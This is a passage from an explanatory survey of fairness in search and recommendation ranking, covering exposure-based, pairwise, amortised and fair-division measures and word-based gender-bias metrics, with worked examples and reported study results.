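This sum is linear in the entries of P, and so are all three fairness constraints. Finding the most useful fair ranking is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. With six applicants it has 36 unknowns, whereas a direct search would have to consider lotteries over all 720 possible orders. A second step, the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition, turns P into a lottery over at most (N − 1)² + 1 lists for N results. The system then draws one of these lists for each search. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a query sees the same order.

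For the six applicants, one best solution under the treatment constraint alternates men and women, starting with a man in 57% of searches and with a woman in 43%. This lowers the list's value to employers by 0.4%. Under demographic parity, the system can show each of these two lists half the time, and the loss is only slightly larger. The choice between the two standards therefore makes little difference when groups are about equally relevant.

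It matters a great deal if the women's relevance scores are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Parity leads to the same lottery as before, so every second applicant has almost no relevance to the employer and the list loses 21% of its value. The two standards also diverged in Singh and Joachims's test on 25 news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance already came close to satisfying the treatment constraint, so enforcing it changed little, while parity moved the second source's first article from rank 5 to rank 1 or 2.

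### When no ranking is proportional

The treatment constraint has no solution in the case with the near-irrelevant women. Their average relevance is 2.5% of the men's, but even the bottom three ranks get 55% as much attention on average as the top three. The men-first list therefore has a treatment ratio of about 22, which would make the men the disadvantaged group although they hold the top three places.

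Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, respond with a one-sided rule. If group A has at least as much merit as group B, the rule requires only:

exposure of A / merit of A ≤ exposure of B / merit of B

The better group may not receive more attention than its merit justifies, and any attention left over may go to the weaker group. The men-first list passes this test when the women are nearly irrelevant and fails it with the original scores, and both results seem right.

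The 2018 linear program can also be infeasible on real data. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019), Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues applied it to an expert search task with 48 topics and 200 candidates for each. It had no solution for most queries, so they had to loosen the constraint to produce rankings.

### Comparing pairs instead of positions

Pairwise fairness is a way of taking relevance into account without position weights. The analyst takes two results from different groups, one of which the searcher prefers, and checks whether the system ranks the preferred one higher. For women and men:

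A(women > men) = P(the woman ranks higher, given that the searcher prefers her to the man)

The ranking is fair if A(women > men), the probability that it places a woman above a man when the searcher prefers the woman, equals A(men > women), the probability that it places the man higher when the searcher prefers him. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) propose this test for recommender systems in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, using clicks as the sign of preference. They separate pairs from different groups from pairs within a group, because overall accuracy can hide a pattern in which one group is always ranked below the other. They also compare only results that held users' interest equally after the click, so that clickbait does not distort the comparison.

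The test's result for the six applicants depends on whose preferences the analyst uses. Some employers find a particular woman suitable and a particular man unsuitable, but the men-first list always ranks the man higher. If the analyst uses individual employers' preferences, accuracy is therefore 0 for pairs in which the employer prefers the woman and 1 for pairs in which the employer prefers the man, the worst possible result. If the analyst uses average relevance, no woman is preferable to any man, so the test has nothing to compare and finds no fault. Beutel and colleagues prove the first case more generally, showing that a system whose predictions are correct on average for each group can still fail the pairwise test.

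Beutel and colleagues ran the test on a large Google recommender. For a small percentage of requests, the system showed two randomly chosen relevant items in second and third place, in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. The team then checked how often the ranking model placed the clicked item above the other. One sensitive subgroup made up about 0.2% of all items. When a pair had one item from this subgroup and one from outside it, the model's accuracy was 35.6% higher if the user had clicked the outside item. The team retrained the model with a penalty for such differences, and the gap fell to 2.6%. In most live tests, overall user engagement did not change.

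The original model ranked each group's items above the other's about as often as users preferred them. This made it fair by a rough version of the proportional standard, but it still failed the pairwise test badly. The retrained model showed the subgroup's items more often than their click rates justified. The two ways of accounting for relevance can therefore conflict. Beutel and colleagues consider the extra exposure reasonable because it ensures that users who want those items can find them.

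Pairwise fairness doesn't require choosing a browsing model, and earlier the women's share of exposure ranged from 1% to 42% depending on that choice. But it treats a mistake between ranks 1 and 2 the same as one between ranks 99 and 100. Beutel and colleagues show that equal overall accuracy gives clicked items from both groups the same average rank, but groups with the same average rank can still receive quite different amounts of attention.

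Narasimhan and colleagues extend the approach to several groups and to continuous attributes such as age, and build the constraint into training. In the expert search, a model trained without the constraint treated gender as a strong sign of expertise and often ranked women above men, with a gap of 0.96 between the two accuracies. Training with the constraint reduced the gap to 0.10 and slightly improved overall accuracy, from 0.53 to 0.54. In simulated data, however, closing a gap of 0.28 lowered overall accuracy from 0.92 to 0.86.

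They also warn that comparisons across groups can be unreliable. If sports fans rate sports videos and cooks rate cooking shows, nobody has carefully compared the two. In that case they suggest either requiring equal accuracy within each group or ignoring the labels and requiring each group to win half of the cross-group pairs, which is a form of parity.

### Relevance scores that undervalue a group

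The main objection to all these measures is that the relevance scores may be biased against a group. Singh and Joachims note that the women's 0.03 disadvantage could come from 3% of employers being gender biased, but they set the problem aside. Labels that people write to train text rankers can be biased in the same way.

Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, study the case in which a system learns relevance from clicks. They suppose that users undervalue one group by a constant factor β:

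apparent relevance = β × true relevance

If β is 0.6 for the women, meaning that employers pass over 40% of the suitable women they look at, the women's apparent relevance falls from 0.76 to about 0.46, and their proportional share of exposure falls from 49.0% to 36.6%. The men-first list gives them 35.5%, so it appears fairer as employers discriminate more, with its treatment ratio rising from 0.57 to 0.95.

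Estimating β is harder than estimating position bias because a system can change a result's rank but not its group. Vardasbi and colleagues assume that the true scores of both groups follow the same distribution. They find the β that makes the two sets of scores most alike, then divide the undervalued group's scores by it. Doing this separately for each query would make the groups equally relevant in every query, which would turn the merit standard into parity. They therefore pool many queries, so that a group can still be more relevant for some queries and less relevant for others.

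One test used about 205,000 scores from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with simulated bias against one gender. With β at 0.6, the ratio of the undervalued group's exposure target to the other group's fell to 60% of its correct value on average. The correction raised it to 90%. The correction also improved ranking quality in 30 of 32 setups built from two web search datasets. In the two exceptions, the undervalued group's true average relevance was only about 0.3 times the other group's, so the assumption of equal distributions was badly wrong.

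The correction answers the objection, but it relies on an assumption about the groups that cannot be confirmed from the clicks. Vardasbi and colleagues argue that equal distributions are the reasonable default unless there are explicit reasons to expect a difference. Supporters of parity make much the same assumption. The remaining disagreement is whether equality should hold for each list or only across many lists.

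### Groups whose relevance is known less precisely

Scores can also be correct on average for every group but much less informative about the individual members of one group than another. Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, give an example with 12,000 applicants for 500 college places. A model has detailed information about the 10,000 majority applicants and gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives them all a probability of 0.1. If admissions staff read applications in order of probability, they fill the class with majority applicants before reading any minority applications, although about 200 minority applicants are qualified.

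Proportional exposure does little to help qualified minority applicants. The minority group is expected to supply 200 of the 1,190 qualified applicants, or 17%. If the college gives the group 17% of the places in every part of the list, staff fill the class after about 650 applications and admit around 11 minority applicants. A qualified majority applicant then has about a 49% chance of admission and a qualified minority applicant about 5%, because most of the minority group's exposure goes to people who turn out to be unqualified.

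Rastogi and Joachims propose a different rule, Equal-Opportunity Ranking. Down to any rank, the list should contain about the same fraction of each group's expected qualified members. In the college example, staff would fill the class after reading about 460 majority and 840 minority applications, and would admit 42% of the qualified people in each group. They would read about 1,300 applications instead of 560, so the college would bear a substantial part of the burden created by the model's imprecise predictions. The extra reading would also provide better data about the minority group, which could make later predictions more precise.

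This does not solve the problem of biased scores. Rastogi and Joachims assume that the predicted probabilities are accurate on average within each group and that human reviewers recognize qualified people without bias. If reviewers undervalue minority applicants, reading more of their applications will help less than estimated.

### The scale of the relevance score

Proportional exposure requires relevance scores with meaningful ratios. Probabilities qualify, since an applicant with a score of 0.8 is one that twice as many employers find suitable as an applicant with 0.4. Even then, the claim that the first applicant deserves exactly twice the attention is a value judgment. In their 2019 paper, Singh and Joachims let the designer define merit as relevance, its square or its square root. For two equally large groups with relevance 0.8 and 0.4, the less relevant group's fair share of exposure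 is 33%, 20% or 41%, respectively.

Many scores have no natural zero. Analysts often rescale them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, as Vardasbi and colleagues did with the exam results. Rescaling the six applicants' scores this way gives 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

| Merit score | Women's fair share | Treatment ratio, men first |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of relevance | 49.5% | 0.56 |
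| Relevance | 49.0% | 0.57 |
| Square of relevance | 48.1% | 0.60 |
| Relevance rescaled from 0 to 1 | 20.0% | 2.20 |

The rescaled scores keep the order of the applicants and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Yet the same list, which gave the women far too little exposure under the original scores, now gives them almost twice what they deserve.

Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, argue that researchers adopted relevance as a measure of worthiness largely for convenience. Relevance was originally meant to put results in a useful order, and it usually represents value to the searcher, which may differ from what an applicant deserves. They tested relevance scores learned from simulated clicks on three datasets. The ratios of the groups' average scores were close to the true ones, but for individual results, the correlation between the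 learned and true orders was only 0.09 to 0.27. Using the learned scores instead of the true ones changed the measured group fairness only slightly, though the findings depended on how the scores were normalized.

Group averages estimated from clicks may be good enough for calculating a treatment ratio if the clicks are unbiased and the relevance scale has a meaningful zero. Scores for individuals are much less reliable. A rule that only requires equal attention for equally relevant results at least avoids the need to decide how much more attention a more relevant result deserves.

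## The view that equally relevant results deserve equal attention

Two equally relevant applicants cannot share first place, so one gets less exposure in any single list. Under logarithmic weights, second place gets 37% less than first. Raj and Ekstrand point out that the only practical remedy is to vary the ranking, so that whoever comes second in one search can come first in another.

Researchers have developed two ways to apply this view to rankings. Amortised fairness tracks the attention each person receives over many searches and adjusts later rankings to make up for any shortfall relative to their relevance. Expected exposure treats each query separately and measures whether a system that shuffles its results gives equally relevant ones the same attention on average.

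### Keeping an account of attention

To check whether each person's total attention is proportional to their total relevance, *Equity of Attention* scales both to add up to 1 in each ranking. The measure of unfairness is the gap between the two totals:

Unfairness = Σ over people of |total attention − total relevance|

When the six applicants appear with the men first, the top man has 17.2% of the relevance and gets 30.3% of the attention. The third man has 16.8% of the relevance but gets 15.1% of the attention, so he, like the women ranked below him, gets less than his share. Unfairness is 0.30 after one search and 1.82 after six searches with the same list. If the site rotates the order so that each applicant holds each rank once, everyone has an average exposure of 0.55 and unfairness after six searches is 0.12. The remaining unfairness comes from small differences in relevance, which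 rotation ignores. Rotation reduces the list's value to employers by 0.8%.

On a real site, future searches are unknown, so the paper's algorithm handles one search at a time. It picks the order that brings the running totals closest to balance. To protect quality, the new order must keep at least a set fraction of the original list's discounted cumulative gain. Considering every possible order of thousands of results would take too long, so the algorithm reorders only 100 candidates, made up of the few most relevant and those owed the most attention.

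The researchers tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guest ratings as relevance and repeating the same search 20,000 times. Most ratings were close together near the top of the scale, while attention falls steeply with rank. In the harshest setting, where only the top listing received any attention, unfairness grew linearly when listings were ranked by relevance alone. Without a quality floor, the algorithm brought unfairness back close to zero about once every n searches, where n is the number of listings (1,728 in Geneva and 4,529 in Hong Kong).

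A quality floor made less difference at first, because many listings tied for the best rating and could take turns at the top without lowering the ranking's quality. Under some floors, unfairness later began to grow again, because none of the listings with the largest deficits could take first place without breaking the floor. Results were better when the searches used seven different ratings, such as cleanliness and location, because different listings scored highest on different ratings. In a test on about 20,000 queries from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, each author appeared in only a few rankings, so balancing the attention authors received took longer.

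Adding up attention across different queries means that an accountant passed over in searches for accountants could get the missing attention in searches for nurses, where it is useless. The quality floor limits this but does not rule it out. The account also uses the system's own relevance estimates. Raj and Ekstrand note that this avoids the problem of missing human judgments, but any bias in the estimates carries over into the account.

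### Comparing a shuffled ranking with an ideal one

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, avoid the problem of useless repayment by measuring each query separately. They start from relevance grades given by human judges. Their ideal system chooses at random among all the orders that put higher grades above lower ones, so results with the same grade have the same expected exposure, which serves as their target. The loss is the squared distance between actual and target exposure:

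Loss = Σ (exposure − target)²

= Σ exposure² − 2 × Σ (exposure × target) + Σ target²

The sum of squared exposures measures disparity and is large when a few results get most of the attention. The middle term, without its minus sign, measures relevance and is large when attention goes to results with high targets. The last term is the same for every system that answers the query.

If judges grade all six applicants as suitable, each has a target of 0.55. The fixed men-first list has a loss of 0.29, and rotation has a loss of 0. Tossing a coin to decide which group goes on top still has a loss of 0.09, because the order within each group never changes.

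Now suppose only the first two of the six applicants are suitable. With logarithmic weights, which are less steep than those Diaz and colleagues use, three ways of ranking the applicants compare as follows.

| Ranking | Disparity | Relevance term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, suitable applicants on top | 2.11 | 4.06 | 0.08 |
| Shuffle all six | 1.82 | 3.64 | 0.21 |
| Shuffle only within each grade | 2.03 | 4.06 | 0 |

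Shuffling everyone gives the lowest disparity but the highest loss, so a system has to control where it adds randomness. One method, Plackett–Luce sampling, draws the top result with probability proportional to its score raised to a power α, then draws each later result the same way from those that remain. With α = 0, every order is equally likely, and with a very large α, the list is almost always in the usual order. With α = 1, the first of the six applicants would be on top in 17% of searches and the last in 16%. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, a woman would be on top in only 2.5% of searches.

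Diaz and colleagues compared Plackett–Luce sampling with a method that swaps random pairs of positions and ignores the scores. They applied both to the output of 440 search systems from a 2004 TREC track and to two movie recommenders. At the same level of disparity, Plackett–Luce sampling kept more relevance. A standard quality measure computed on the original fixed lists could not show any difference between the two methods.

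They also trained a neural network directly on the loss, using a web search dataset with 10,000 queries. It scored 0.238 on a summary measure of the balance between relevance and disparity, compared with 0.229 for shuffling the output of networks trained in the usual ways. The improvement is statistically significant but small, so shuffling the output of an ordinary ranker already provides most of the benefit.

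The loss depends heavily on how the relevance scores are grouped into grades. If each of the six scores counts as a separate grade, the only ideal order puts the men first, and that list's loss falls from 0.29 to 0. Small errors in the scores could then determine who is always on top. Balagopalan and colleagues warn more generally that noisy relevance scores can make fairness measurements arbitrary.

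### What fairness on average leaves out

Equal expected exposure equalizes average attention across possible random rankings, so the attention applicants actually receive can still differ. Suppose ten employers search for an engineer, and the site randomly reorders the same six applicants each time. Each applicant has a 16% chance of never being on top, and on average about one of the six never is. Strict rotation gives everyone a turn, but only once a cycle is complete, which may be too late for someone who needs a job this month. Similarly, a Geneva host who gets the top place once in about 1,728 searches may give up before their turn comes.

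How much searchers lose depends on which results the system shuffles together. When the women are nearly irrelevant, shuffling all six applicants lowers the list's value to employers by 22%. Shuffling the men among themselves at the top and the women among themselves below lowers it by only 0.3%, but keeps every woman below every man.

Changing the order also makes a search engine less predictable. An employer who repeats a search may find the same candidate in a different place, unless the system keeps the order fixed for each user. Diaz and colleagues regard the effect of randomisation on user satisfaction as an open question, particularly the cumulative effect over many searches.

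### Attention from the wrong employers

Both methods treat all attention to a query's results as equally useful to the people listed. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, object that a site could show men mostly for high-paying jobs and women mostly for low-paying ones while giving everyone a fair amount of exposure. They instead measure impact, which in their main analysis is exposure to each user multiplied by relevance to that user, summed over all users.

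Their example has two users and two items, which we can think of as employers and applicants. The first employer's relevance scores are 0.8 for applicant A and 0.3 for applicant B, and the second employer's are 0.5 and 0.4. Employers look only at the top result.

| Ranking rule | Impact for A | Impact for B | Total value to employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
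| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Fair division | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Proportional exposure puts A on top for the first employer every time and for the second employer 30% of the time. B gets an impact of 0.28, less than the 0.35 a random order would give. B would also prefer A's places, which would give B an impact of 0.42. Saito and Joachims prove that such losses can grow with the size of the market. In the market they construct for the proof, with 100 employers and 100 applicants, the weakest applicant gets at most 4% of the impact a random order would give.

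Saito and Joachims borrow two requirements from the theory of fair division, which studies how to share scarce goods. Nobody should prefer another person's places to their own, and nobody should do worse than under a random order. To find such a ranking, they maximise the product of everyone's impacts instead of the sum. A single zero makes the product zero, so the resulting ranking cannot leave anyone with nothing. In the example, it shows A to the first employer and B to the second. Saito and Joachims prove that the ranking fully meets both requirements when only the top place counts. For longer lists, it comes close if each item has enough others very similar to it.

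Simulations with 100 users and 50 items varied how strongly popularity determined relevance. At the strongest setting, sorting by relevance left 80% of items at least 10% worse off than a random order would, and proportional exposure left 40% that much worse off. Maximising the product did this to almost no items, but it reduced the value to users. A compromise version that gives more weight to relevant items reduced the value to users by about 4% compared with proportional exposure, but distributed impact more evenly.

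Fair division works well here because employers want different things. With only one employer, every applicant values the places in the same way, so envy disappears only when all applicants get equal exposure. The basic method would therefore give the near-irrelevant women as much attention as the men, with the 22% loss to the employer. The compromise version gives the more relevant applicants more attention, but someone must again choose how much more, a choice Saito and Joachims wanted to avoid.

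The requirement that nobody do worse than under a random order is also debatable. Saito and Joachims see a random order as what a platform could offer without any effort, so in their view a ranking that leaves someone worse off than that actively harms that person. Someone who thinks applicants should earn attention through relevance will reply that a weak applicant has no claim to the attention a random order would give them.

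### Measures that reward a plain relevance sort

Researchers designed most of these measures for repeated or random rankings, but evaluators often apply them to one fixed list per user. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) examines this case for versions of amortised attention and expected exposure adapted for recommender systems. If relevance is yes or no and there is only one round of recommendations, both measures reach their fairest value when the system puts as many relevant items as possible at the top.

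The proof for amortised attention compares two neighbouring places in a ranking. Suppose they receive attention of 1.0 and 0.9, and relevance is 1 for a relevant item and 0 for an irrelevant one. With the relevant item on top, the gaps between attention and relevance are 0 and 0.9, which total 0.9. With the irrelevant item on top, they are 1.0 and 0.1, which total 1.1. Moving a relevant item above an irrelevant one therefore never makes the ranking less fair by this measure, and repeating such swaps sorts the whole list by relevance. The same argument works for the squared gaps in expected exposure.

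Swapping two relevant items changes neither score, so in a single list the measures fail to detect the inequality they were meant to capture, in which one of two equally good results is always first. Repeating the search with varied orders solves this for expected exposure, but not for this version of amortised attention when relevance is yes or no. No item can receive attention above 1, so every relevant item falls short, and the shortfalls add up to the same total however the items share the top places. The original measure in *Equity of Attention* avoids this by scaling attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1.

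Rampisela also compared 16 sets of recommendations on each of six datasets, produced by four recommenders, each run alone and with each of three methods of making the results fairer. On every dataset, the same set scored best on both measures. On four of the datasets, that set also scored best on ordinary relevance measures. A good score on either of the two measures may therefore show only that a recommender is accurate.

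Measures of individual fairness disparity have the opposite problem. They multiply or divide each item's exposure by its relevance and compare the results for pairs of items. They give the fairest score when the visible part of the list contains as few relevant items as possible, because relevant items that nobody sees are all treated equally. Rampisela still considers a corrected version of the multiplying form one of the better choices, partly because it needs less information about relevance further down the list. Anyone who uses it should also report a relevance measure.

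Many of the original measures also give nearly perfect fairness scores to very unequal recommendations, and often cannot reach the ends of their scales. Rampisela rescaled several so that 0 is the fairest and 1 the least fair. This makes the scores easier to read, but it also gives a plain relevance sort a perfect score on amortised attention and expected exposure.

### When individual and group fairness conflict

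*Equity of Attention* argues that fairness to individuals automatically produces fairness to groups. If each person's attention is proportional to their relevance, then any group's total attention is proportional to its total relevance. The argument is correct if group fairness also means proportionality, but not if it means parity.

For example, a search might return three men with relevance 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and three women with relevance 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The table shows each person's expected exposure under three rules, with logarithmic weights.

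| Rule | Men at 0.8 | Woman at 0.8 | Man at 0.4 | Women at 0.4 | Women's share | Loss to employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle equally relevant applicants | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 45.2% | 0% |
| Keep relevance order, favour the top woman | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 50% | 0% |
| Shuffle everyone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 50% | 8.8% |

Shuffling equally relevant applicants is fair to individuals but gives the women less than half of the total exposure. The site can reach parity without making the rankings less relevant for employers by putting the more relevant woman first in 70% of searches, but she then gets 38% more exposure than a man with the same score. Only the last rule satisfies both standards, and it does so by ignoring relevance. Suppose everyone who scores 0.8 receives exposure a and everyone who scores 0.4 receives exposure b. The men's total is then 2a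 + b and the women's is a + 2b, and these are equal only if a = b.

The two aims still overlap. Diaz and colleagues divided web pages into three groups by PageRank, a measure of how prominently other pages link to them. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored about 0.11 on a measure of the balance between relevance and group parity. Training for equal exposure among equally relevant pages raised this to 0.14, even though it ignored the groups, and training for group parity raised it to 0.18. Diaz and colleagues caution that their standard ideal will give too little exposure to a group with lower relevance grades, and suggest a different target in such cases.

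The extra attention for the top woman in the example may not be favouritism, because her score may understate her relevance. If women score lower because employers undervalue them, a woman who scores 0.8 is more relevant than a man with the same score, and even individual fairness would require ranking her above him more often.

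## The view that bias lies in what the results say

The measures described so far require a group label for each result. An analyst can usually assign one to a job applicant or a biography, but most web pages don't belong to a group. They can still be biased in what they say. For example, an article on how to become a chief executive may refer to every executive as "he". Researchers who study this kind of bias score the text of each result and then weight the scores by position. They consider a ranking fair when the pages near the top mention women and men about equally, or mention neither.

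The possible harm also differs. An applicant with a low rank may lose a job, whereas one-sided pages affect what readers believe about women and men. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, call this representational harm and consider it important because users tend to accept search results as a reflection of the world.

### Separating the ranker from its input

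The method comes from research on political searches. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, gave each tweet in Twitter's search results a score s between −1 (Republican) and +1 (Democratic). A tweet then had at most 140 characters, often too few to judge, so they scored its author by comparing the author's interests with those of known supporters of each party. For each query they calculated three quantities:

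Input bias = average of s over all relevant tweets

Output bias = average of B(1), B(2), …, B(k), where B(x) is the average of s over the top x results

Ranking bias = output bias − input bias

Input bias is the average bias a searcher would see if Twitter showed relevant tweets in random order. Subtracting it leaves the bias that the ranking adds.

Kulshrestha and colleagues collected results for 25 queries during a week in December 2015 that included one Republican and one Democratic debate. The relevant tweets leaned Democratic on average, and the ranking changed the size of this lean and sometimes its direction. Tweets about each party's most popular candidate leaned toward the opposing party. The ranking reduced this lean for the Democrat and increased it for the Republican, so people who searched for the Republican saw more Democratic-leaning tweets.

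Other researchers have continued to measure viewpoints. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues note in *Evaluation metrics for measuring bias in search engine results* (2021) that results can favour one view because engines choose them by relevance. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) introduces DUO, which scores how much perspectives vary at different ranks and needs no labelled documents.

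### Counting gendered words

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, adapted output bias to gender. They took 32 words for each gender, such as "she", "woman" and "her", or "he", "man" and "him", and used them to calculate a page's female and male gender magnitude. There are two variants:

Term frequency: magnitude = Σ over the gender's words found in the page of log(number of occurrences)

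Yes/no: magnitude = 1 if the page contains any of the gender's words, and 0 otherwise

The logarithm limits the effect of repetition, but in the published formula it also means that a single "he" adds nothing, because log 1 is zero. In the yes/no variant, a single "he" counts as much as forty.

Let g(i) be the male magnitude of the page at rank i minus its female magnitude. Rank Bias, or RaB, is the plain average of these differences down to the cutoff k, and Average Rank Bias, or ARaB, averages RaB over every prefix:

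RaB(k) = (1/k) × [g(1) + g(2) + … + g(k)]

ARaB(k) = (1/k) × [RaB(1) + RaB(2) + … + RaB(k)]

Positive values mean more male content and negative values more female content. The score for a search system is the average over many queries.

These scores are informative only for non-gendered queries, which contain no word, name or concept that refers to a particular gender. Someone who searches for early pregnancy symptoms, for example, should get pages about women. Rekabsaz and Schedl started from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages with real queries from Bing. They picked the queries whose results leaned most strongly toward either gender and asked crowd workers to classify them. This produced 1,765 non-gendered queries, including "what is the meaning of resurrect". Because the selection favoured queries with lopsided results, average scores on this set are a poor guide to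 the typical Bing search.

Rekabsaz and colleagues later narrowed the set to 215 queries for which two researchers agreed that gender bias in the results would be socially problematic. One such query is "when do babies start eating whole foods", because results that mention only mothers would support the idea that childcare is women's work.

### The position weights inside ARaB

The formula for ARaB contains no explicit position weights, but they follow from the double average. The page at rank i belongs to every prefix of length i or more, and it makes up 1/x of the average for a prefix of length x. Adding up these fractions and dividing by k gives the page's weight:

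w(i) = (1/k) × [1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/k]

With a cutoff of 5, the first page has a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 0.457. The next four have weights of 0.257, 0.157, 0.090 and 0.040, and all five add up to 1.

This amounts to another browsing model, in which the reader is equally likely to stop at any rank down to the cutoff and judges by the average of the pages read so far. With a cutoff of 5, attention falls much faster than under the logarithmic model. The fifth page gets 9% of the first page's weight, compared with 39%. The slope also depends on the cutoff, so with a cutoff of 10 the fifth page gets 29% of the first page's weight. ARaB scores at the two cutoffs therefore assume different reading behavior as well as covering different numbers of pages.

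As an example, suppose that a search for "how to become ceo" returns five pages of 100 words each, with these numbers of gendered words:

| Rank | Male words | Female words | g(i), yes/no variant | Weight in ARaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | +1 | 0.457 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.257 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.157 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0.040 |

RaB is zero because the first and last pages cancel out. ARaB is 0.457 − 0.040 = 0.417, because readers are much more likely to see the page about men. If the only gendered words are "he" and "she", the term-frequency variant also gives a RaB of zero, with an ARaB of 0.76 (using natural logarithms). The yes/no variant gives the pages at ranks 2 and 4 the same score, although the page at rank 2 mentions mostly men and the one at rank 4 mostly women.

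### Neutral pages and balanced lists

ARaB has no upper limit in its term-frequency form, which makes it hard to compare between queries. Rekabsaz and colleagues replaced the signed difference with a neutrality score between 0 and 1. For a page with m male and f female words, and a target of equal representation, their formula simplifies to:

neutrality = 1 − |m − f| / (m + f)

A page with six female and four male words has a neutrality of 0.8, and a page that mentions only one gender has a neutrality of 0. Pages with no gendered words count as fully neutral, and in their experiments, pages with just one gendered word did too. The word list now had 158 words for each gender, including first names for which at least 75% of US babies given the name were of that gender.

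The fairness of a list is the sum of its pages' neutrality scores, multiplied by logarithmic position weights. Dividing by the highest sum that any reordering of a background set of pages could achieve gives the normalized score, NFaiRR:

FaiRR = Σ over r of neutrality(r) / log₂(1 + r)

NFaiRR = FaiRR / highest possible FaiRR

The five pages above have neutrality scores of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and a FaiRR of 1.03. If the background set contains at least five neutral pages, the highest possible FaiRR is 2.95, so NFaiRR is 0.35. If the background set contains only these five pages, NFaiRR is 0.66. Scores from studies with different background sets are therefore not directly comparable.

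*Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes NFaiRR for judging each page separately. It gives the example of two sets of results for "who is the best football player". One mixes pages about women with pages about men, and the other is less balanced. Every page in both sets mentions only one gender, so NFaiRR gives both sets a score of zero.

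Their alternative, TExFAIR, is a version of AWRF, the measure that compares groups' shares of exposure with a target. It calculates the exposure of words instead of pages. Let M be the sum, over all ranks, of the fraction of the page's words that are male, multiplied by the position weight, and let F be the same sum for female words. With equal representation as the target:

TExFAIR = 1 − R × |M − F| / (M + F)

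R is the share of exposure that goes to pages with at least one gendered word. Apart from R, this is the neutrality formula applied to the whole list. R matters when few pages contain gendered words. If nine pages have none and the tenth contains a single "he", the list scores 0.94. Without R it would get the worst possible score, because all its gendered words are male.

The table compares the measures on the CEO example and three other lists of five pages. Each page that mentions only one gender has four gendered words, and the background set for NFaiRR contains plenty of neutral pages.

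| List | RaB, yes/no | ARaB, yes/no | NFaiRR | TExFAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO example | 0 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| CEO example in reverse order | 0 | −0.42 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Only-male and only-female pages alternating, male first | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Only-male pages | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only ARaB shows which gender comes first in the CEO example. Abolghasemi and colleagues object that NFaiRR gives the last two lists the same score. But someone who opens only one page from the alternating list will read only about men or only about women, so judging pages separately makes sense for that reader. TExFAIR better suits people who read several results. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, writes that most recent studies of gender bias in document ranking use NFaiRR.

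In *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) compared NFaiRR with both variants of ARaB on real results. They used BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, to retrieve the top 10 passages for each of the 1,765 non-gendered queries. For each measure, they sorted the queries from most to least biased and divided them into four equal groups. The two middle groups under NFaiRR shared only about half their queries with the same groups under the ARaB variants, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The overlap was greater in the most and least biased groups. A method that reduces bias on one measure may therefore not reduce it on another.

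### What word lists miss

All these measures depend on a short list of words. A page that refers to a famous scientist only by surname may contain none of these words and so count as neutral. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that their list only approximates gendered content and that treating gender as binary leaves people out. A page that refers to a nonbinary person as "they" would count as neutral, just like a page that mentions no one.

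Klasnja and colleagues tested how much the choice of words matters by keeping a random 25%, 50% or 75% of a list of 400 gendered terms. The scores changed noticeably, especially for NFaiRR. Shorter lists also gave a narrower range of scores, most of all for ARaB, which made it harder to tell biased queries from unbiased ones. The earlier studies used lists of different lengths, so some of the differences between their results may come from the lists.

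Klasnja and colleagues also checked which text features correlated with the scores, using a program that rates more than 70 psychological characteristics of a text. References to men had the strongest correlation with all three measures. References to women came second for both ARaB variants but were not among the top five for NFaiRR, and the researchers suggest that NFaiRR may itself be biased. A simpler explanation is that most gendered passages in the collection may be about men. In that case, the number of male words would largely determine how unbalanced a passage is, even though the formula treats the genders alike.

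Comparing result lists avoids the need for word lists. In *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison*, Ratz, Schedl and colleagues (2024) run a non-gendered query alongside a male and a female version of it. Their measure, ComSRB, is how far the original results skew toward those for one of the gendered versions. If a search about nurses returns much the same pages as a search about female nurses and few of those for male nurses, the results lean female, whatever words the pages contain. Ratz and colleagues found that measures based on gendered words were highly sensitive to wording and that ComSRB reduced this problem.

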